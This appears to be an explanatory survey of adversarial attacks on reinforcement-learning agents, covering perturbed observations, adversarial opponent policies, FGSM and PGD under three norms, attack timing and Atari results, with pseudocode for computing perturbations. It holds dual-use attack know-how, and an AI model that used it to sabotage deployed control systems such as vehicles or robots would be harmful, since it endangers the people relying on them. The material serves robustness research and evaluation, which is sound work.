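# Adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning policies: perturbed observations and adversarial opponents

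## What can an attacker of a reinforcement-learning agent change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces its spread from board games, where agents reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, to driving and mobile robots. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an agent, called the victim, fail. The attacker can slightly alter what the victim observes, or can play against it and use ordinary moves to lead it into bad actions.

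### An agent that plays Pong

The Atari game Pong illustrates the basic terms. Two paddles bat a ball across the screen, and a player scores when the other one misses. The game runs on an emulator, software that imitates the old console. The *state* is everything in the emulator's memory that determines what happens next, such as the position and velocity of the ball. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agents no access to that memory, only the picture on the screen, which is the *observation*. The agent responds with an *action*, in this case a joystick movement, and receives a *reward* equal to the change in score, +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost.

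The *return* is the total reward over an episode. An episode of Pong is one game to 21 points, so the return runs from −21 to +21. During training, most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ just below 1 for every step of delay. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions or probabilities of actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

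Many papers write "state" to mean the observation. The distinction matters for attacks because an attacker can change the image the agent receives without affecting the ball's motion in the game.

### How the networks choose actions

Two training methods produced most of the victims in this literature. The older one is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced. Its network takes in the screen and outputs a Q-value for each available action, of which there were between 4 and 18 in the games they tried. A Q-value estimates the discounted return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training moves each Q-value towards the reward received plus the discounted best Q-value at the next step. Mnih and colleagues used the same design for all their games but trained a separate network for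 each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

Because the agent takes the action with the highest score, an attacker can change the action by changing the scores only slightly. If "up" scores 0.90 and "down" scores 0.88, a shift of a few hundredths in the right direction is enough to move the paddle down instead of up.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy directly. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a network that outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The objective is clipped to remove the incentive for large policy changes in a single update. For continuous actions, such as the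 force on a robot's joint, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian (a bell curve), and the agent samples the force from it. A value network, V(s), provides the expected return from the current state. It is used only in training and, unlike a DQN, does not score individual actions.

### Screens and joint readings

Most experiments use one of two test beds. The first is a set of Atari games. Mnih and colleagues converted each 210 by 160 colour frame to grey, then shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. They stacked the last four frames because a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The network's input is thus 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224, numbers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) kept this format and rescaled brightness to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004.

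The second test bed is MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control simple robots. The observation is a list of physical readings, such as joint positions and velocities, and its length depends on the robot's body. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the two-legged Walker2d had 17 readings, the four-legged Ant had 111 and the Humanoid had 376. Positions and velocities have different units, so a change of 0.05 could be large for one reading and small for another. Zhang and colleagues measured their perturbations on normalised readings, which share a common scale.

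### Editing the input, or joining the game

An *observation perturbation* is a change that the attacker makes to the victim's input without changing the true state. Zhang and colleagues write it as a function ν. When the environment is in state s, the victim receives ν(s) and chooses its action accordingly, and the environment then transitions from s. Their example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS reading and hits a wall, though the plan would have been fine if the reading had been correct. In Pong, the attacker could alter a few pixels of the screen image that the victim receives, without moving the ball itself.

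Perturbing observations directly requires access between the sensor and the network, which is often unavailable. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by doing something physically possible. The pedestrian cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can send orders that appear in a rival's market data but cannot change anyone else's orders. Such people can influence what the victim observes only through their own actions.

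The other way to attack an agent is through another player in the same environment. An *adversarial policy* controls that player, using only its ordinary moves, and is trained solely to make a particular victim fail. In two-player Pong, it would control the other paddle. The victim still receives accurate *natural observations*, meaning observations produced by the environment itself, but the adversary's moves change the true state, as any opponent's would. Gleave and colleagues built such opponents for two-player robot games in MuJoCo, where each robot's observation includes the positions of the other robot's joints. The opponent controls that part of the victim's input through how it moves its body.

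The victim's policy stays fixed during both kinds of attack. For an adversarial policy, this makes the attacker's problem much simpler, because the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The two-player game then becomes a single-player one, which the attacker can solve with a standard algorithm such as PPO.

Wu and colleagues name five targets for an attacker: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes attackers who insert actions into the victim's action channel, and others who manipulate rewards or the environment's dynamics to mislead the agent while it is still learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates poisoning attacks, which interfere with training, from evasion attacks, which leave the trained model alone and alter what it receives in use. Observation perturbations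 and adversarial policies both act on a finished policy, so they belong to the second group. Gleave and colleagues justify assuming a frozen victim by noting that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A frozen victim cannot learn from its defeats, so an attack that works once can go on working.

### What the attacker knows

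In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and can use them to compute gradients, the rates at which the network's outputs change with each number in the input. The attacker uses these to find the most damaging direction in which to change the input. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker can feed the network inputs and read its outputs but can't see the weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can at most observe the victim's behaviour.

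These labels vary across the field. NIST uses "black-box" for an attacker who can query the model and "gray-box" for one with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Huang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can run the training environment but does not have the victim's network. Such an attacker trains a separate policy on the same game, computes perturbations against that policy, and applies them to the victim. Using an attack computed on one policy against another is called *transfer*. The attackers in Gleave and colleagues' study could play against the victim as often as they liked and sample its actions, but never saw its weights or activations.

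NIST studies white-box attacks to test systems against the worst case, even though white-box access may seem unrealistic. A defence that fails this test may still hold against a weaker attacker, but a defender can't safely assume that the weights will stay secret.

### How large a change is

Experimenters set a *budget*, ε, the largest perturbation the attacker may make at each step, because an attacker who could repaint the whole screen would beat any agent and the result would be uninformative. They measure the perturbation with a norm. Three norms are in common use, and an image of two pixels shows how they differ. Suppose the attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.03 and darkens the second by 0.04.

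| Norm | What it measures | Size of this perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| L2 | The straight-line distance between the two images | √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 |
| L∞ | The largest single change | 0.04 |

With a budget of 0.05, this perturbation is within the limit under L∞, exactly at it under L2, and over it under L1. The difference between the norms grows with the size of the input. Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can shift each of the 28,224 numbers of an Atari input by ε, which suits changes that are tiny everywhere. An L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, and Huang and colleagues consider it for attackers who would rather change a few pixels a lot. Zhang and colleagues used L∞ throughout and allowed 1/255 on Atari screens, which is one grey level per pixel. For their PPO-trained robots, they allowed 0.05 on Walker2d's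 normalised readings and 0.075 on the Humanoid's.

An adversarial policy is limited by the rules of the game and, in the robot games, by the simulated physics, not by a budget of this kind.

### Why self-play ought to help

Many of the agents attacked with adversarial policies were trained by *self-play*, meaning against current or past copies of themselves or of their training partner. There is a reasonable game-theoretic argument that this should make them hard to beat.

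A game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains the other loses, as in Pong. Every fixed policy has a best response, the policy that wins the most against it. Two policies form a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains why equilibria matter so much in two-player zero-sum games. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, such a game has a single value, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy can expect at least that value against any opponent. *Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from this guarantee. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond the value of the game, so an equilibrium policy has zero exploitability.

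In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the game's value is zero. A player who picks each move with equal probability has an exploitability of zero. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of one point per round, because the best response, always playing paper, wins every round.

When an agent keeps training against itself, it loses reward whenever its copy exploits a weakness, and training pushes it to fix that weakness. If training converges to a point where each side plays a best response to the other, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can do better by changing strategy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that self-play provably converges to such an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go.

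In games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, self-play can cycle instead of converging. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that favours rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and its policy remains exploitable at every stage. Even if an idealised procedure is proven to converge, a neural network trained for a finite time may not. Gleave and colleagues note that deep self-play may fail to converge, or may reach only a local equilibrium, where small changes of policy bring no gain but a very different policy might. Copies of one agent also tend to resemble each other, so a weakness that only an unusual opponent would expose can survive long training.

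Checking for such weaknesses directly is rarely feasible, since computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. Researchers usually freeze the policy and train an opponent against it instead. Whatever that opponent wins beyond the game's value is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, so an adversarial policy can be used for evaluation as well as attack. Exploitability measures only worst-case performance. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play, which makes it no better by this measure than a program that always resigns.

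### Why a policy is not an image classifier

Many of the techniques for perturbing observations come from image classification, where the attacker adjusts a photograph until a network assigns it to the wrong class. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain that these techniques don't transfer perfectly because a frame of Pong has no correct label, as a photograph of a cat does. The agent learns only from rewards and is never told which joystick movement was right. Gradient attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step way of raising a network's loss, need a label to compute that loss. Huang and colleagues use the action that the victim ranks highest, which makes sense only if the victim already plays well.

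An agent's mistakes also accumulate, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. A paddle that has moved the wrong way begins the following frame in the wrong place, and a few such frames can put the ball out of reach even if the later observations are clean. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives this compounding as the reason why it is hard to choose one fixed attack strength for training. Its example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. The agent could lose nearly all the information in its observation on open ground and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes the crossing virtually impossible.

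Some mistakes do not reduce the victim's reward. In one game of Pong that Lin and colleagues illustrate, a small perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, changed the victim's action from "up" to "down", and the victim missed. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward. An attacker therefore has to decide when to attack as well as how, and an episode of L steps offers 2^L possible schedules. For the same reason, the number of changed actions is a poor guide to the harm done. Lin and colleagues measure an attack by how much it reduces the reward.

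## How is an FGSM perturbation computed under each norm?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as a linear function, for which a short formula gives the best perturbation within a budget. The formula depends on the norm that measures the budget. Finding the exact best perturbation for the network itself would require searching over every permitted image.

### From a linear function to a network's loss

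A linear function f(x) = w·x multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation η changes its output by w·η, whatever x is. Suppose the attacker may change each number by at most ε, which is an L∞ budget. The output rises most if the attacker moves every number by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, so η = ε·sign(w). This raises the output by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

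Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built FGSM on this observation. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output rises by εmn, which means that many individually invisible changes can add up to a large one. An Atari input has 28,224 numbers, so with weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the output rises by 0.28. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel, and with weights of equal size the output would typically move by less than 0.002. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a tool for testing trained policies, count random noise as a special case of adversarial attack because it exposes the same sensitivity to the input, though by this arithmetic it is a very weak attack.

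Vulnerability grows with input size n at a rate closer to √n than to the linear growth in the estimate εmn, because networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, whose size shrinks as 1/√n. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved this for many standard architectures before training in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They found in experiments that the effect persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it.

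A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss J is nearly so. Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the observation x. For a small perturbation,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η.

The gradient g now takes the place of the weights, so the best L∞ perturbation is η = ε·sign(g). An attacker who has the victim's weights can compute g by backpropagation. Training uses the same procedure to differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input.

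For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the sign step is exactly the most damaging perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the sign step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For deep networks, Huang and colleagues argue that the approximation works because these networks often learn functions made of large linear pieces. Their Atari networks consist of linear layers separated by rectifiers, which replace negative values with zero. The Q-values of such a DQN are exactly linear in the input until the perturbation crosses into another piece.

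### A loss without a correct action

Huang and colleagues substitute the victim's own favourite action for the correct label that a frame of Pong lacks. Write π(a|x) for the probability that the victim gives to action a, and a* for the action with the highest probability. The loss is

J(x) = −log π(a*|x).

J is the cross-entropy between the victim's action distribution and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*. The attacker picks a* from the clean observation and holds it fixed while computing the gradient. If the victim gives "up" a probability of 0.6 and "down" 0.4, then a* is "up" and J = −ln 0.6 = 0.51. A perturbation that raises J makes "up" less likely. With more than two actions, the attacker does not choose which of the other actions become more likely.

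In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) recommend the same substitution for image classifiers, but for a different reason. When they trained a classifier on FGSM images made with the true labels, it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They concluded that a one-step attack using the true label changes the image in a regular way, from which the classifier learns to infer the label. They called this effect label leaking. It disappeared when the attack did not use the true label.

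The substitution assumes that the victim usually acts well. If the victim's most likely action is bad, an attacker who makes it less likely may help the victim. The loss also doesn't include rewards, so J can rise as much in a frame where the action hardly matters as in one where it decides the point.

PPO with discrete actions needs no adjustment, because its network already outputs π(a|x). Huang and colleagues applied the loss to TRPO and A3C, which also train a network to output action probabilities. Any fall in π(a*|x) hurts an agent that samples its actions, even if a* remains the most probable action. If the probability of "up" drops from 0.60 to 0.55, the agent plays it about five fewer times in every hundred such frames. Continuous actions can't be listed and ranked, so attackers use other objectives.

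### Why a greedy DQN needs a softmax

FGSM needs a nonzero gradient, which is a problem with a DQN because it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Its policy gives that action probability 1 and every other action probability 0. The loss is then −log 1 = 0, and it stays at 0 when the attacker changes a pixel slightly. With the earlier scores of 0.90 for "up" and 0.88 for "down", a tiny change might lower the first to 0.899, but the agent still plays "up" with certainty. The loss jumps only where the top two scores tie and the action changes. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel.

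Huang and colleagues' remedy is to pass the Q-values through a softmax, which converts any list of scores into positive probabilities that sum to 1:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/T).

The temperature T controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest score, and Huang and colleagues set it to 1. Scores of 0.90 and 0.88 then become probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495. A small change in either score now changes the loss, so the gradient is no longer zero. The attacker uses the softmax only to compute the perturbation. The victim still chooses the action with the highest score, so a perturbation that narrows the gap without reversing it leaves the victim's action unchanged. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also compute FGSM on a DQN by treating the Q-values as inputs to a softmax.

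Differentiating this loss at temperature 1 gives

g = Σ_b p(b) · (∇Q(b) − ∇Q(a*)).

Each term points in the direction that closes the gap between a* and one rival most quickly, and rivals with higher Q-values receive more weight. With two actions there is only one rival, so the temperature changes only the length of g, which none of the three FGSM formulas depends on. With more actions, a low temperature concentrates the attack on the rival with the highest Q-value, and a high temperature spreads it over all of them. The size of Q-values depends on a game's rewards, so a temperature of 1 can spread the attack more evenly in one game than in another.

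### The best step under each norm

Huang and colleagues derive a version of FGSM for each of the L∞, L2 and L1 norms. They set the budget for each norm to the size, in that norm, of a perturbation that changes each of the d input numbers by ε. The budgets are therefore ε for L∞, ε√d for L2 and εd for L1.

| Norm | Budget | Best perturbation for the linearised loss | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
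| L∞ | ε | ε·sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ |
| L2 | ε√d | ε√d·g/‖g‖₂ | ε√d‖g‖₂ |
| L1 | εd | The pixels with the largest gradients, each pushed to its limit until the budget runs out | At most εd‖g‖∞ |

Under L∞, the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. Under L2, the pixels share one limit, and the attacker does best by moving along the gradient, which changes each pixel in proportion to its effect on the loss. Under L1, each unit of change counts equally toward the limit regardless of the pixel, so the attacker should change the pixels where the gradient is largest.

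The last column follows from a general rule, proved by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, that to first order the loss rises by the budget times the *dual norm* of the gradient. L∞ and L1 are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual.

If pixels could take any value, the L1 attacker would spend everything on a single pixel. Real pixels have a darkest and a brightest value, 0 and 1 on Huang and colleagues' scale. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove that within these limits the best first-order step fills the pixels in order of gradient size, as Huang and colleagues do. (Huang and colleagues' paper ranks the pixels by a gradient in θ, the network's weights. This is a misprint for the gradient in x.)

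Some software omits the pixel limits from this calculation. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* includes a function that puts the whole L1 budget on the largest entry of the gradient, splitting it only if several entries tie. With a budget of 28 and no ties, the pixel could change by at most 1, so a single step followed by clipping would leave at least 27 of the budget unused.

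### A four-pixel example

If an observation has four pixels (d = 4) and gradient g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0), then ε = 0.1 gives an L2 budget of 0.1 × √4 = 0.2 and an L1 budget of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

| Norm | Perturbation | Calculation | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 | 0.08 |
| L2 | (0.183, −0.073, 0.037, 0) | 0.2 × √0.30 | 0.11 |
| L1 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |

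For a victim that gives "up" a probability of 0.60 and "down" 0.40, these rises would lower the probability of "up" to about 0.55, 0.54 and 0.49. Only the L1 perturbation would make "down" more likely than "up".

The L1 figure assumes that the first pixel has room to rise by 0.4. If its brightness is already 0.8, it can rise by only 0.2. If the second pixel is bright enough, the attacker then uses the other 0.2 to darken it, and the predicted rise falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14.

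The order of the three results does not depend on the numbers chosen. Before pixel limits bind, every gradient satisfies

ε‖g‖₁ ≤ ε√d‖g‖₂ ≤ εd‖g‖∞.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because no entry of g exceeds the maximum absolute value. The three are equal only if every entry of g has the same absolute value. The inequality reflects how the budgets are nested. Any perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε has an L2 norm of at most ε√d, and any perturbation within that L2 limit has an L1 norm of at most εd. An attacker with the L1 budget can therefore make every perturbation available under the other two, and many more.

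The three budgets therefore share the same ε but are not equivalent. If an L1 attack does more damage than an L∞ attack at the same ε, part of the reason is that the L1 attacker has more freedom. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same scaling and argue that it keeps the ratio of image to perturbation constant across norms. Their argument assumes that each pixel changes by a similar amount, but the best L1 perturbation is concentrated in a few pixels.

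Work on image classifiers often uses much smaller L2 and L1 budgets than Huang and colleagues' scaling would give. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs each stored as 3,072 numbers, Croce and Hein give 8/255 as the standard L∞ budget, 0.5 as the standard L2 budget and 12 as their own L1 budget. The scaling would turn 8/255 into an L2 budget of 1.7 and an L1 budget of 96.

The predicted rises are also less reliable for larger changes. An L∞ step of 0.001 stays close to the original image, where the linear approximation is most accurate. An L1 step can turn a black pixel white, and the gradient at the original image may not predict the loss well after such a large change.

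### The budgets on an Atari screen

For an Atari input, d = 28,224 and √d = 168. With ε = 0.001, the L∞ attacker can change each number by 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. The L2 budget is ε√d = 0.168. That is enough to change a single pixel by about 43 grey levels, but the attacker spreads the change across the input according to the gradient.

The L1 budget is 28.2, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. Most pixels need less than a full-range change to reach the value the attacker wants, so the budget usually covers more than 28. Croce and Hein calculate that if brightness values were uniformly random, the best step would change somewhat more than twice as many pixels as the budget number, which here means at least 56, or about 0.2% of the input. In L2 distance, 28 full-range changes are about 30 times the L2 attacker's budget.

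The complete calculation for a victim with discrete actions is short:

```
input: observation x, victim's network N, budget ε, norm

scores ← N(x)                  # Q-values for DQN, logits for PPO
p  ← softmax(scores)           # temperature 1
a* ← action with the largest p # held fixed from here on
J  ← −log p(a*)
g  ← gradient of J with respect to x
d  ← number of entries in x

if norm is L∞:  η ← ε · sign(g)
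if norm is L2:  η ← ε · √d · g / ‖g‖₂
if norm is L1:
    η ← 0;  left ← ε · d
    for each i, from largest |g_i| to smallest:
        room ← 1 − x_i if g_i > 0, otherwise x_i
        step ← min(room, left)
        η_i  ← step · sign(g_i)
        left ← left − step

return x + η, clipped to the range 0 to 1
```

Logits are the scores that a PPO network computes just before its softmax, so for PPO the second line reproduces the victim's actual probabilities. The victim acts on the returned image, and the attacker repeats the calculation for the next observation. Each attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is little enough computation to run at every step of an episode.

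### Many small steps

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean observation. If the loss curves, the best direction changes as the perturbation grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. For an L∞ budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

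x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α·sign(∇J(x_t)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest permitted one when a step takes it outside the budget. The L∞ projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The L2 projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is within the budget. The L1 projection is harder because the result must satisfy both the budget and the pixel limits. Croce and Hein found that earlier L1 attacks applied these two limits one after the other, so they could not reach some permitted images and were weaker as a result. They derived an exact projection that takes roughly d log d operations. The attacker can also start from a random point within the budget and keep the best of several runs.

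To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of several images from two standard sets. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers and concerns the loss on a single image. An attacker of a policy wants to lower the return over a whole episode, and maximising J in every frame may not do that.

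A classifier that has learned to resist one-step attacks can still fail against iterated ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier on one-step attacks. With a budget of 16 grey levels, it classified 74% of images correctly under the one-step attack but 1.5% under the iterated version.

For DQN victims, Fischer and colleagues define PGD with k steps as k rounds of FGSM, each of size ε/k, plus the projection. For all k steps, they keep the same target, which is the action that the network ranks highest on the clean observation. If the attacker chose a new target after every step, then once the victim switched to a wrong action, the next step would push it away from that action and start to undo the attack. PGD also serves as a baseline for newer attacks. For example, the 2025 paper *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports PGD results with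 a budget of 1/255 against a PPO agent that plays Pong.

### Norms in current software

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a library of these attacks for DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which they use for continuous actions. They constrain perturbations with L∞ when the victim's actions are discrete and with L2 when they are continuous. PGD takes ten steps of size ε/10 by default. The library's PyPI page, *RoAd-RL*, lists both norms as options for FGSM and PGD, but no L1 version. The closest alternative is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes only the few input numbers with the most influence. IRT SystemX's library *ADARO-RL* has separate gradient attacks for discrete and continuous actions and accepts L1, L2 and L∞.

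The meaning of ε depends on the norm. Huang and colleagues multiply the L2 budget by √d, but Mohan and colleagues do not mention doing so. If ε is the plain L2 limit, every perturbation allowed against a continuous-action victim would also fit within the L∞ budget of the same ε, but some perturbations within that L∞ budget would exceed the L2 limit. The attacker of the SAC agent would then have less freedom than the attacker of the DQN, the opposite of the order in the four-pixel example.

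Mohan and colleagues tested the attacks on LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings such as position and speed. They averaged each agent's return over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided by its return without an attack, so 1 means no damage. The SAC agent scored 0.97 under FGSM and 0.59 under PGD, as one would expect if the gradient changes direction between PGD's steps. FGSM did more damage to the DQN, which scored 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD.

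Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step was enough to push the DQN's observations across a decision boundary. The step size may also have contributed. FGSM moves every reading with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. With ten steps of ε/10 and no random start, a reading reaches the edge of the L∞ budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the gradient is positive for seven steps and negative for three, the reading ends up only 0.4ε from where it began.

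The PPO agent's return rose under attack, to 1.28 times its normal level with FGSM and 1.43 times with PGD. The agent was already a poor player, with a best average training return of 122.5 against the DQN's 273.4. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading the result as robustness and suggest that small perturbations acted as noise that happened to help. The result also fits the weakness in Huang and colleagues' loss, since steering a poor player away from its preferred action can improve its play.

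## How much do FGSM perturbations hurt agents that play from pixels?

In the first experiments, from 2017, perturbations too faint to see often cut an Atari agent's score by half or more. In later tests, agents trained with PPO had similar or larger losses. Newer agents that act from a running memory of past frames also lost much of their score, but the perturbations in those tests were far larger.

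### The first tests on Atari games

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) or asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO, PPO's predecessor, limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel, all of which update one shared policy and value network. All the agents used the same basic network design, so architecture is unlikely to explain differences in how easily they failed.

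For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. For some pairings, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one policy met this threshold. Each reported result is the average return over ten episodes in which the attacker perturbed every frame.

With an L∞ budget of 0.001, FGSM cut the return by 50% or more in many cases. A change this small disappears if the image is rounded back to 8 bits, so the attacker needs access to the network's input after rounding. Agents trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, but DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to L∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

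At equal ε, the L1 attack did the most damage, partly because its budget is looser.

On a clean frame of Pong, the DQN agent gave its highest Q-value to a good move. An L1 attack then changed a few pixels by a large amount, creating a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. The pixels with the largest gradients in this frame formed something that the network treated as a ball, although the FGSM formula doesn't refer to balls. In a second example, an L∞ perturbation also made the agent miss, but with no visible change to the picture.

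### Perturbations computed on another policy

Huang and colleagues also tested in two ways whether perturbations computed on one policy work against another. In the easier test, the attacker knew the victim's training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, but not the random starting weights, and used another good policy trained with the same algorithm. In the harder test, the attacker did not know the algorithm either and used a policy trained with a different one. The researchers tried every combination of source and victim among their best policies.

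The attack was most effective when it used the victim's own gradients, less effective with gradients from another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least effective with gradients from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even then, it significantly reduced the return in most games, particularly at larger ε.

For most combinations of game and algorithm, L1 perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm were nearly as damaging as those computed on the victim itself. The false ball may explain this, though Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation. Any network that has learned to follow the ball may react to a second one, whereas a faint pattern spread over the whole screen may depend on the details of one network's weights.

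### FGSM against random noise

Huang and colleagues did not compare FGSM with random noise, so their results don't show how much of the damage came from the direction of the perturbation. Kos and Song (2017) made that comparison in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, using an A3C agent that played Pong from 42-by-42-pixel frames. Their noise added a random amount between zero and a set maximum to each pixel. A maximum of 0.02 hardly affected the agent and 0.05 severely reduced its score, whereas FGSM succeeded with a perturbation size of 0.001.

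The comparison is slightly uneven because the noise could only brighten pixels, while the FGSM perturbation could also darken them. This asymmetry is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference.

Kos and Song also mapped which action the agent chose for images close to a single frame. One axis of the map followed the FGSM direction and the other a random perpendicular direction. The map was fragmented, with small shifts leading to different actions. It stayed fragmented after they merged the six joystick commands into the paddle's three options of moving up, moving down or staying still. Some of the fragmentation may come from sampling. An A3C agent samples its actions, and they plotted the most common of seven samples at each point, so the map would look speckled wherever two actions were almost equally likely, even if the probabilities were the same at every point.

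### Attacking fewer frames

An attacker who perturbs every frame does more work than necessary and is easier to detect. Kos and Song tried three ways to reduce this work, all with a perturbation budget of 0.001.

Perturbing only every tenth frame was not very effective. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing a new one for every frame, with only a tenth of the gradient computations. Reuse probably works because a Pong screen changes little over ten frames.

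Their third attack perturbed a frame only when the victim's own value network, given the clean frame, estimated a future return above 1.4. The aim was to disrupt the agent when it was about to score. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode, close to the 125 of the every-tenth-frame attack, but it was much more damaging.

A high value estimate doesn't always mean that the next action matters. In Pong, the estimate should be high once the ball has passed the opponent, when nothing the agent does can change the outcome of the point. Lin and colleagues based their timing on the action probabilities instead. They computed

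c(s) = max_a π(a|s) − min_a π(a|s)

and attacked only when c(s) was at least a threshold β. If the agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, then c is 0.88, and the agent has a strong preference. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is 0.03, and any action will probably do. A threshold of 0.5 would select the first frame and skip the second.

For a DQN, they computed c from the same softmax that Huang and colleagues used. Two actions with Q-values of 0.90 and 0.88 then give a c of only 0.01, even if the choice between them is important, so an attacker may need a different threshold for each game.

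Lin and colleagues tested this rule on DQN and A3C agents in five games: Pong, Seaquest, Chopper Command, Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. Instead of FGSM, they used a slower optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small change that makes the victim choose a particular action. They targeted the action the victim rated lowest and stopped the search once the largest pixel change was below 0.007, a little under two grey levels.

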